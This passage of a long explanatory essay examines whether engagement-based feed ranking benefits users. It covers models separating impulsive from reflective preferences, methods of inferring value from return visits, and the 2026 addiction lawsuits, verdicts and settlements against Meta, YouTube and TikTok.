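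Facebook gave up more in 2018, when it began to favour posts from friends and family over viral content. Use fell by about 50 million hours a day, and Zuckerberg said the service would be "stronger over the long term" (Huddleston, 2018, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*). Clegg later cited the loss as evidence that Facebook does not simply try to maximise the time people spend on it. This fits the defenders' broader argument that a service which leaves people worse off will eventually lose them, so a company planning for the long term has to look after them. The argument works only if people notice the harm, connect it with the app and find it easy to leave.

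### Where the demand for outrage comes from

Critics often blame ranking for the spread of outrage and trivia. Clegg answered that emotive language and arresting pictures attract readers because of "human nature", as newspaper editors learned long ago. He added that Facebook has a financial reason to limit hateful posts, because advertisers do not want to appear beside them.

The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips made the argument from audience demand in their study of far-right videos on YouTube. They proposed that many viewers already held views that television did not cater for, whereas journalists had described recommendations leading moderate viewers to extremists. Lost jobs and social isolation had made some people receptive, and spare time let them watch for hours. YouTube made it easy for creators to supply them, since one person with a webcam can make an hour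 of video in an hour. When YouTube restricted advertising on political videos, creators turned to donations. At one point, the psychologist Jordan Peterson received more than $33,000 a month from his supporters. Because such payments are voluntary, it is hard to describe the viewers who make them as victims of a recommendation.

Their main evidence is that views of the most extreme channels had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube began demoting such videos in January 2019. If recommendations had been creating the audience, it would probably have kept growing until YouTube changed them.

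But YouTube says it began demoting sensational tabloid videos in 2015, and it dates its turn towards satisfaction to 2016, so either change could have affected far-right channels before January 2019. Munger and Phillips also concede that outsiders cannot fully separate viewers' interest from the effect of the algorithm. A rival study led by Horta Ribeiro had found that many people who commented on far-right videos had previously commented on milder channels, which fits both a change in their views and a better supply of what they already wanted. Horta Ribeiro (2019) responded that Munger and Phillips had touched on "a key issue".

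When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The company offers this as proof that it does not profit from such material. The rise also means that the earlier ranking had shown people more of it than would have maximised watch time, so audience demand cannot fully explain how much of it they were shown.

### What would refute this view

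Researchers can test the platforms' case. If people who took a month off then asked for much less money to stay away, habit would account for a good part of the original price. If people demanded payment to quit on their own but would pay to have everyone quit, the sums in the valuation studies would partly reflect a wish not to be left out while others stay.

A long A/B test could show whether a change affects watch time and user retention differently. If a new ranking raised watch time but lowered return visits over the following year, watch time would have failed as a measure of value, but return visits would still be a plausible one. If both rose while viewers rated the videos lower and their well-being declined, neither would be good evidence that the service was worth it.

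The argument from competition would be easier to judge if users could take their contacts and posts to a rival that ranked differently. If many left, that would suggest that many of them had been staying because they lacked an alternative, while few departures would favour the platforms. A platform could test the argument from audience demand by giving similar new users different rankings for several months and then letting all of them choose from the same videos. If those who had seen more outrage kept choosing more of it than the others did, the ranking would have helped to create the demand.

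## The view that behaviour misleads even a well-meaning platform

YouTube replaced its metric twice because it had misread what viewers' behaviour meant. Some researchers expect any platform that learns from behaviour to make the same mistake, even one with no interest in profit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of crisps, so the host assumes he wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that bowl too and goes home wishing he had eaten less.

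The paper, later published in *Management Science*, turns this story into a mathematical model. The platform in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it can see only what they do. The authors assumed good intentions so that any harm in the model would come from misreading users, not from the pursuit of revenue.

### A viewer with two selves

The model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The authors call them system 1 and system 2, after a well-known distinction in psychology, but they use only the bare idea of a conflict between the two. The user watches a stream of items one after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

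- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self so strongly that the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. The authors call this "moreishness".

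While the reflective self wants more, the user keeps watching and the two selves do not conflict. She watches one item for certain, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items she wants is therefore

1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1/(1 − q)

Each of them gives her v and costs her W, so together they are worth (v − W)/(1 − q).

After that she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. She watches one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which gives

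p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

Unwanted items are worth nothing to her reflective self and still cost W each. Adding the wanted and unwanted items together gives the paper's two main formulas:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows what to expect from a visit, so the user stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. The table shows the results for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

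| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | – | – | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

As p rises from zero to 5/6, sessions double in length and the user's benefit disappears. If p rises any further, she quits and session length drops from ten items to none. The paper proves that when only p can change, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit, because as long as she has some benefit left, the platform can raise p a little more without losing her. The paper suggests that this explains why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

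When p is zero and v is fixed, sessions get longer only if q rises, and the user gains from every extra item. In that case, the platforms' defenders would be right that longer sessions are a sign of happier users.

The model assumes that users can predict how much they will overuse an app, which may be too optimistic. Suppose p is 0.9 but the user thinks it is 0.5. She expects to watch six items for a net gain of four units, but on average she watches 14 for a net loss of four, and she will keep doing so until she corrects her estimate. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines how far ahead users must look to steer an algorithm towards their own interests, using a similar model in which the reflective self decides whether to watch and the impulsive self determines for how long.

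### Crisps and salad

A real platform cannot adjust p directly. It can change things it observes, such as the topics and formats it favours, but each change may shift v, q and p together in ways the platform cannot see. The paper calls the set of combinations of v, q and p that the available content can produce a "content manifold". It compares different manifolds to different kinds of food, such as salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

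Whether more engagement is good for users depends on which quantities a change raises. Better science videos might raise both value, v, and q, so people stay longer and gain more, while cliffhangers might raise only moreishness, p. Many changes will raise both value and moreishness, since videos that are hard to stop watching are often more enjoyable too. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, while W and q stay the same.

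| p | v | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 14 | 0.5 |

The user is best off when p is about 0.55. A platform that pursues longer sessions will help her up to that point and harm her beyond it, but the session length it measures will rise throughout.

Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to watch a long series of videos when one short video would have done. Suppose p is zero and a change raises q from 0.8 to 0.9 while lowering v from 2 to 1.4. Sessions double from five items to ten, but net benefit falls from 5 to 4. In the model, engagement and user benefit can provably diverge in only two ways. If the content that produces the longest sessions is worse for users than other available content, then either it is more moreish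 or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item.

They also show that maximising session length is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If p never exceeds 0.05 and v always stays within 0.05 of 2, a user whose best session is five items long loses at most about 0.6 from a benefit of roughly 5. These conditions might describe a site of calculus tutorials, but they are a poor description of a platform that carries both lectures and celebrity gossip.

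### Why an A/B test of session length cannot settle it

Suppose a company tests a new ranking and finds that the average session grows by 20%, from five items to six. In the first example, an increase in q from 0.80 to 0.83 would have this effect and raise the user's benefit from 5 to 6. An increase in p from 0 to 0.5 would lengthen sessions by the same amount but lower her benefit to 4. Testing the ranking on ten times as many people would measure the 20% more precisely, but would not show which of the two changes had caused it.

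The full distribution of session lengths doesn't help either, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged. If v is 4 and W is 1, a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gets a benefit of 14, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gets 2, yet both watch six items on average. The formula for session length also doesn't include v, the value of an item, so as long as people keep coming, a change that made every video twice as valuable to them without affecting p or q would look like a failure in such a test.

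*The Inversion Problem* (2023), which the three authors wrote with the economist Jens Ludwig, argues that more behavioural data cannot solve this by itself. A submarine's crew can work out a distance from a sonar echo only because they know how fast sound travels through water. Similarly, a company needs a theory of how wants lead to clicks before it can infer wants from clicks. The paper suggests comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. A large gap between the two would suggest that people are clicking on impulse.

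Kleinberg and his co-authors propose several other checks, including counting the people who stay away. Suppose 100 people all have v = 2 and q = 0.8, but their values of W are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. When p is zero, all of them visit and watch 500 items in total. When p is 0.8, only about 41 visit, and although each watches nine items, the total falls to 367. A company that measured only session length would see an 80% rise and miss the 27% fall in total viewing.

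Changes to an app's design can also help show whether people are watching on impulse. A reminder to take a break gives users a chance to reflect, so if many leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay lengthens viewing of gossip videos much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. The number of suggestions on a page may matter too. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, a page with ten of them has a 65% chance. A company that chooses the number of thumbnails by testing engagement will therefore tend to show more than is best for users, although in some cases the opposite happens.

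Companies already track more than session length. In *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), Tom Cunningham, a former data scientist at a large platform, argues that executives care mainly about long-run user retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for it. But losses in retention may take longer to appear than a test lasts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, gives two examples. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, which mainly let in more clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than they were. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, before the later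 rise that the company often cites. In both cases, a short test that measured only engagement would have favoured the worse ranking.

These cases support the claim that short-run behaviour misleads companies, but they do not show that users have two selves. Clickbait also works on people with perfect self-control, because they cannot tell that an article is bad until they open it. Cunningham compares this to choosing apples by their looks and finding they have no taste.

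Other evidence from the workshop goes against a simple reading of the model. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spend less time on the platform and return less often. The model predicts that ranking by engagement would drive people away if all it did was raise p. So either the ranked feeds also give people more of what they value, or people come back for some reason other than value.

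### Inferring value from return visits

Opening an app may take more thought than watching one more video, so return visits may be better evidence of value than minutes watched. Researchers at Meta (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues) developed this idea in a 2024 conference paper, *System-2 Recommenders*. They object that users in the earlier model either visit or quit, whereas real people visit more or less often depending on how satisfied they are. Because impulse can also bring people back, the researchers use the timing of visits, not just the number, to separate the two motives. They assume that a visit that appeals to impulse makes people more likely to return only for a short time, while the effect of a valuable visit lasts.

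In their model, each past visit raises the rate at which the user comes back:

return rate = μ + sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

Here s is the time since a past visit, and μ is the rate at which the user would open the app anyway. On average, a visit leads to a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through value. These effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂ respectively, and the researchers assume that b₁ is larger.

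The simulations used b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1. If time is measured in days and a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25, then immediately after a visit, impulse adds 1 visit a day to the return rate and value adds 0.25. A day later, impulse adds only about 0.02 and value 0.09. Videos that tend to bring a viewer back within the hour are therefore probably moreish, while those that tend to bring her back the next day are probably valuable to her. With enough data, the platform could estimate her impulsive and reflective tastes separately and rank only by the reflective ones.

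The researchers prove that the data can have only one explanation of this kind if several conditions hold. The two effects must fade at different speeds. The platform must know the relevant features of each item and must have shown the user a wide enough variety of items. What it shows her also must not depend on when she visited before. An ordinary feed breaks this last condition whenever it learns from an earlier visit.

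The researchers tested the method only on data generated from their own model. It estimated the user's tastes very poorly when the two effects faded at the same speed, and improved as the difference in speed grew. That experiment used about a million visits by a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to supply as many. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help if those people also have similar reflective tastes.

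In the simulations, ranking by engagement gave users only about half the achievable value when their impulsive and reflective tastes conflicted even slightly. But the researchers defined engagement as the sum of the two tastes, so this result follows largely from the model's setup and is weak evidence of how much value users lose on a real platform.

Habit is a more serious problem. Someone who has opened the same app at breakfast for three years will probably open it tomorrow, whatever she saw today. If videos that build such habits have a lasting effect on her visits, the method will count that effect as value. Agarwal and his co-authors say that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. They expect people to get bored with content that appeals only to impulse, and they cite research linking value with retention. That may hold for most users, but it is least likely to hold for people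 with a compulsive habit, who are the most important users for the method to identify.

They also warn against the simpler goal of maximising daily users, because a platform could raise that number by making each visit moreish enough to trigger another. Pinterest's tests cannot rule this out because they counted return visits without measuring what prompted them.

Cunningham's experience at platforms suggests that retention identifies some kinds of bad content better than others. Demoting clickbait and spam usually raises retention, but demoting what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and extreme partisan politics, often lowers it. In surveys, users are also fairly positive about much of this sensitive content, so some of it may serve their reflective preferences. Companies may still have good reasons to limit it, such as its effects on other people, but the behaviour of the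 people who enjoy it does not reveal those reasons.

### Whether the reflective self is the real one

All these methods treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's own. On a poster presenting their paper, Kleinberg and his co-authors wrote, "We think of System 2 as the agent's true preferences." Critics reply that this is a value judgement. If a person plans to read in the evening but watches comedy until midnight, the inconsistency alone does not show that watching comedy was the mistake. She may have been too strict when she made the plan.

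Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make this argument against behavioural economics in general. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but the data do not show whether the higher price is too high or the lower one too low. In another experiment, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more chocolate bars and fewer apples than those who chose after lunch. Again, the result does not show which snack is right. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that economists who correct such choices are imagining a perfectly rational person trapped inside the real one, and that psychology does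 not support this picture.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. That mistake is easy to identify because price is a standard that doesn't depend on the buyer's state of mind, but there is no such standard for choosing videos.

Some economists and philosophers have tried to keep the idea of a mistake without the inner rational person. *The Econ within or the Econ above* does this with structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not the reasoning that produced them. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives up the assumption that people have true preferences waiting to be found. He thinks we probably combine the many sides of our experience into a single judgement only when we have to make a choice or answer a question. He would still judge welfare by people's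 choices, but only by selected ones. If he is right, asking users what they think of their feed does not uncover an existing preference, and their answers may depend on when and how the company asks.

The objection is strong against treating v and W as facts that a platform could discover with better data. *The Inversion Problem* partly concedes in a note that "we cannot ever hope to measure true preferences". But the model's main conclusion does not depend on dismissing impulsive pleasure. Suppose each unwanted item gives the user pleasure worth 0.5 to her. In the original example with p = 0.8, the four unwanted items then cost her 2 instead of 4, and her net benefit is 3 instead of 1. That is still less than the 5 she gets when p is zero. Making the feed more moreish would help her only if the pleasure of an unwanted item were worth more than whatever she would otherwise have done, such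 as sleeping.

In some cases, most people would side with the reflective self. *The Inversion Problem* describes an audit which found that Facebook's feed ranked posts from friends of a different race lower, even after accounting for users' interest in the posts. In surveys, users valued posts from same-race and different-race friends equally. The auditors found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Some users may have hidden their real preferences in the survey to look fair, but few of them would want Facebook to act on the bias.

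People sometimes show which of their conflicting preferences they favour, for instance by switching on break reminders or accepting limits on their own future use. These choices are better evidence of what they want than a researcher's opinion of how they should spend an evening, though Infante and his co-authors could reply that people make these choices in a particular mood too. That objection also applies to watch time, because a platform that ranks by minutes watched is acting on choices people make while a video is already playing. The platform needs a reason to prefer those choices to the ones people make beforehand.

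## The view that companies pursue time spent against their stated goals

American states and private plaintiffs allege that the harm the largest platforms do to users is more than an accidental result of following their behaviour. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) summarises the states' claims that Meta built features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and misled families about the risks. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in August 2026 that Meta watched how often and how long people used its products because, if they step away, the company is "not going to make any money", as Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large platforms, makes the narrower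 charge that some designs are addictive and that the companies have not dealt with the risk.

These accusations need different kinds of evidence. A target for minutes per user shows what managers wanted, but they may have sincerely believed, as YouTube wrote in 2012, that people who watch longer are happier. An old target does not show what a company wants today. Internal research can show that a company knew of a harm, but proving deception also requires a public statement that misled people.

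### Targets for minutes

Much of the evidence about targets comes from a trial in Los Angeles in February and March 2026. A 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 18 February her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Mark Zuckerberg about time spent.

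Lanier showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg aimed for a 12% increase in the time people spent. Daily Journal reported that he also presented later "milestones" that called for average daily Instagram use to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. He contrasted both with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend".

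Zuckerberg agreed that Meta once had such goals and said he had decided to replace them with a focus on usefulness. He said that milestones were not goals, and that time spent was a proxy for value because people do more of what is useful to them. Lanier asked whether people also do more of what is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied, adding that he did not think it applied here.

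The 2015 email proves that there was a target for time spent, which Zuckerberg does not dispute. It does not prove that he misled Congress, because his testimony was about the present and the goals could have been dropped by then. The milestones are harder to dismiss because they run up to 2026. They imply 15% more minutes per user in three years and, by the revenue formula, 15% more advertising income per user if nothing else changes.

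Still, a forecast of time spent can look like a target, because a company that sells advertising has to predict minutes in order to predict revenue. The 46 minutes was a prediction if managers responded to slower growth only by lowering the revenue forecast, but it was an objective in practice if they asked the ranking team to make up the missing minutes or rejected product changes that would reduce time spent. Zuckerberg's reported testimony does not show which of these Meta did.

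A company can also stop giving its staff goals for time spent while its software still optimises for engagement. The best evidence of this comes from a separate case that New Mexico brought against Meta. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), New Mexico's First Judicial District Court relied on testimony from Arvind Narayanan, who had earlier analysed Twitter's published code. He testified that Meta's recommendation systems maximise engagement for all users, including teenagers, and that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments. The court also cited an internal presentation from June 2023 in which Meta's researchers wrote that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

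That presentation is stronger evidence of a recent objective than the milestones are, because it describes what went into the ranking score. It shows that Meta ranked teenagers' feeds largely by predicted behaviour. But engagement terms can include likes, comments and shares as well as time spent, so the presentation doesn't prove that Meta was trying to keep teenagers on the app for as long as possible.

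YouTube's best-known target was public long before the trial. John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), which includes an account by YouTube executives, describes how the company resolved in 2012 to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineer, had argued for prioritising watch time in an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time". YouTube reached the goal in October 2016.

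This is about as clear a record of a working objective as any platform has provided. But it is weak evidence of bad faith, because YouTube had publicly explained its switch to watch time. YouTube also began demoting tabloid-style videos before it reached its target of a billion hours, and it kept them demoted despite the early loss of watch time. So even a company with an explicit watch-time target sometimes accepted a loss, at least when it expected to recover the time later.

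The internal document reported in 2021 had already shown that TikTok pursued user retention and time spent. Passages from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, which faulty redactions let reporters read in October 2024, also show how the company treated attempts to reduce use. According to the American broadcaster NPR, TikTok's staff had worked out that a new user was likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos. They had also tested a prompt that reminded teenagers of a daily time limit. It cut average use by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, and TikTok went ahead with it.

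TikTok proposed to judge the prompt partly by whether press coverage of it improved public trust in the company, and a project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal. A company that wanted teenagers to watch less would have measured their viewing time and looked for a stronger tool. TikTok replied that Kentucky had taken misleading quotations out of context from outdated documents. That may be true of individual remarks, but it does not explain why TikTok settled for a feature that barely changed the time teenagers spent on the app.

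### What Meta knew about harm

The New Mexico court quoted several documents in which Meta's staff discussed heavy use by teenagers. Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of Meta's own studies. It explained that the part of the brain responsible for judgement and planning is still developing in teenagers, so they are less able to limit their indulgence in novelty and reward. A diagram in the presentation showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent.

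In August 2022 another presentation, "Late Night Use", reported that in a given week 18.3% of Instagram's teenage users behaved in ways that Meta associated with problematic use, and 7.4% were on the app at hours when they were probably losing sleep because of it. Lanier confronted Zuckerberg in Los Angeles with another document, on "youth empathy", that referred to known negative effects of more screen time, including disrupted sleep.

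This is good evidence that Meta knew of a problem among a substantial minority of teenagers, but weaker evidence that it had accepted that its products caused the problem. Teenagers who already sleep badly may open Instagram because they are awake, and Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that research had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health. A company indifferent to harm might also have avoided the research altogether. If courts treat every internal study as an admission, executives will have a reason to commission fewer.

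Evidence that a company knew about a problem counts for more when it also shows what the company decided to do. Experts hired by Meta told it that filters imitating cosmetic surgery contributed to body-image problems among girls. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* reports that Zuckerberg considered a ban paternalistic. Meta kept the filters available but did not recommend them. Zuckerberg described this as a balance between well-being and self-expression, and it is at least not a simple case of choosing profit. The notification diagram would be more damaging if there were also a record of someone rejecting a cut in notifications because it would reduce time spent.

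According to *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), Zuckerberg gave the jury the platforms' usual argument that unhappy users leave, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that profitable decisions that are bad for people's well-being do not serve the company in the long run. Zuckerberg added that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. Meta's total revenue was $201 billion in 2025, so that share is at most about $2 billion a year.

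The figure leaves out what teenagers are worth later. An internal document from 2018 advised that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", meaning children of roughly nine to twelve, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. According to another document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back. Reports differ on what was being compared. In Michigan Public's report of the testimony, 11-year-olds were more likely to return to Facebook than its older users were, while in Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), they were more likely to return to Instagram than to competing apps. Either way, somebody at Meta was studying retention among children too young to have an account. A company planning for the long term, as Zuckerberg says he does, has a stronger reason to win over an 11-year-old than this year's advertising revenue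 alone would give it.

### The verdicts

On 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury decided for Kaley. It found that both companies had been negligent, that they knew or should have expected their platforms to be dangerous for minors, and that they had failed to give adequate warning. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, after finding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, report that the jurors put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube, so Meta's share of the $6 million total is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

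The verdict supports the claim that the companies knew of a danger. It does not establish that they deceived anyone, because the jury could award punitive damages for malice or oppression without finding fraud. The jury also did not have to decide whether Meta still had a target for time spent, or whether social media was the main cause of Kaley's illness. She only had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor. Meta pointed to her troubled home life, and YouTube pointed to records showing that she had watched an average of about a minute a day of Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. Two of the twelve jurors sided with the companies throughout, but California required only nine to agree.

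Meta and YouTube asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside. She refused in June, finding ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Each company filed a notice of appeal in July (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*, 2026). Their main legal argument is that American law protects platforms from liability for what users post. Lanier's team had tried to avoid that protection by suing over features such as autoplay, and the judge told jurors to ignore the content of what Kaley saw. An appeal court could therefore overturn the verdict for reasons unrelated to what Meta and YouTube knew.

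A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had reached its verdict in a case in which the state accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual predators and misleading the public about the risks. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. For comparison, an average of about 180,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024.

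Of all the outcomes, this is the most direct finding that a company misled people, but it concerns dangers to children, and the $375 million was not imposed for maximising watch time. Child safety and engagement are still connected through the way Meta recommends accounts. In a 2019 internal review, Meta's staff found that 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults behaving inappropriately towards children, were teenagers. The court attributed such recommendations to a system that suggests whichever accounts a user is likely to engage with. The system could produce this result without anyone at Meta intending it, because it followed predicted behaviour, and its predictions for these users were probably accurate.

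Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the rest of the case without a jury. On 6 August he found that Meta "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement", in part through features that hurt teenagers, and that the resulting harm to young people's mental health was a public nuisance. He compared the apps to a factory whose owner must clean up its pollution but may keep it running. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention, on top of the jury's penalty. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, an average of three hours a day, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

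Biedscheid's ruling is the closest a court has come to adopting the plaintiffs' view, and unlike a jury, he gave his reasons. He accepted that Meta's services help people stay in touch, find communities and run small businesses, and he did not find that Meta set out to injure anyone. He also noted that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram, but held that rivals' contributions to the harm did not excuse Meta's.

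Nine months earlier, Judge Boasberg had concluded from a rise in use of Meta's apps that the company was giving customers what they wanted. The two judges were answering different legal questions, one about competition and the other about harm to children, and both could be right about the facts. Reels can please most adults who watch it while keeping a minority of teenagers awake, and an average rise in minutes per user includes both groups.

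### The settlements

In May 2026 Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube avoided a second trial by settling with the school district of Breathitt County, in rural Kentucky. The district said that students' compulsive use had drained its budget and its teachers' time. The companies agreed to pay about $27 million, with $9 million from Meta, $8 million each from Snap and TikTok, and slightly more than $2 million from YouTube, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026). The district had asked for more than $60 million. Plaintiffs' lawyers had not expected the companies to settle, because the companies had chosen Breathitt County as the first test case. More than 1,300 other districts have similar suits, and the next trial is due in February 2027.

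Meta reached a far larger settlement in August, a week after a federal trial began in Oakland. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payment schedules and found that Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. About $5 billion of that depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube accepting comparable limits, and $459 million settles separate complaints about Facebook users' data. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that reports of $18 billion include a further settlement of more than $1 billion with Texas.

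Under the agreement, users under 18 get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and six in the morning, unless a parent loosens the limits. Videos of at least 22 minutes and messaging do not count towards the two hours. If the three rivals adopt equivalent rules, the limit will fall to one hour per app. The deal is evidence about Meta's aims whether or not such limits help teenagers.

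Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states reveals less than its size suggests, because the judge did not decide whether the states' allegations were true. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on 26 August, the day the parties submitted it, after pressing the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Her approval made it a consent judgment, which a court can enforce like any other order. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, and the trial ended before Zuckerberg was due to testify. In a trial that runs to judgment, each side can challenge the other's documents and witnesses, and a judge or jury then decides which account to believe.

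A company may also settle a case that it expects to win. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely, if not impossible. If that figure were right, a 1.3% chance of the full penalty would have an average cost of about $18 billion, more than the most that Meta can owe these states under the deal. An executive could therefore have signed the deal whether they were sure that Meta had done nothing wrong or feared what the jury would hear next.

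The time limits also do not show that Meta has stopped pursuing time spent. They apply to a group that, according to Zuckerberg, brings in less than 1% of advertising revenue. Even the maximum payment averages about $1.7 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. A cap on adults' use would be a much better test of what Meta is willing to give up.

### The European Commission's preliminary findings

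The Commission has brought its cases under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had not properly assessed the risks and had paid too little attention to warning signs such as how long minors use the app at night. TikTok called the findings false and without merit, and said it would challenge them.

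In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook and named the same four features. Six weeks later, in the American settlement, Meta accepted rules for teenagers on three of them, but not on infinite scrolling. It must silence notifications at night and during school hours, let parents keep autoplay off, and offer a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows. Meta still denied the states' claims, so these concessions do not amount to agreement with the Commission either.

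In a preliminary finding, the Commission sets out its case against a company, which can then examine the file and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission both investigates and decides the case, and no independent judge has tested its evidence at this stage. In a final decision, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and the company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

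The law also does not require the Commission to prove a motive. A platform can break it by failing to study or reduce a risk, even if its managers never thought about advertising revenue. The February and July findings therefore address whether the companies took enough care, and are only indirect evidence of why they built the features.

In November, the European Commission objected in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* to "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a user's interest by showing more and more of the same kind of video. It considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. A well-meaning platform that based its recommendations only on what users watch could produce the same pattern, because unhappy people may well linger on videos about unhappiness. To show that TikTok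 had put time spent ahead of its users, the Commission would need evidence that the company knew about the pattern and left it in place because correcting it would have reduced viewing time or return visits.

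## Does more time leave users better off?

Internal documents can show what managers knew and planned, but not whether extra time on a platform benefited users. If the platforms' defenders are right, people who cut their use should end up worse off. If behaviour is a misleading guide, people should be spending some time on platforms that they do not want to spend. Economists have tested both predictions by paying people to leave platforms, paying them to use their phones less, and selling them limits on their use.

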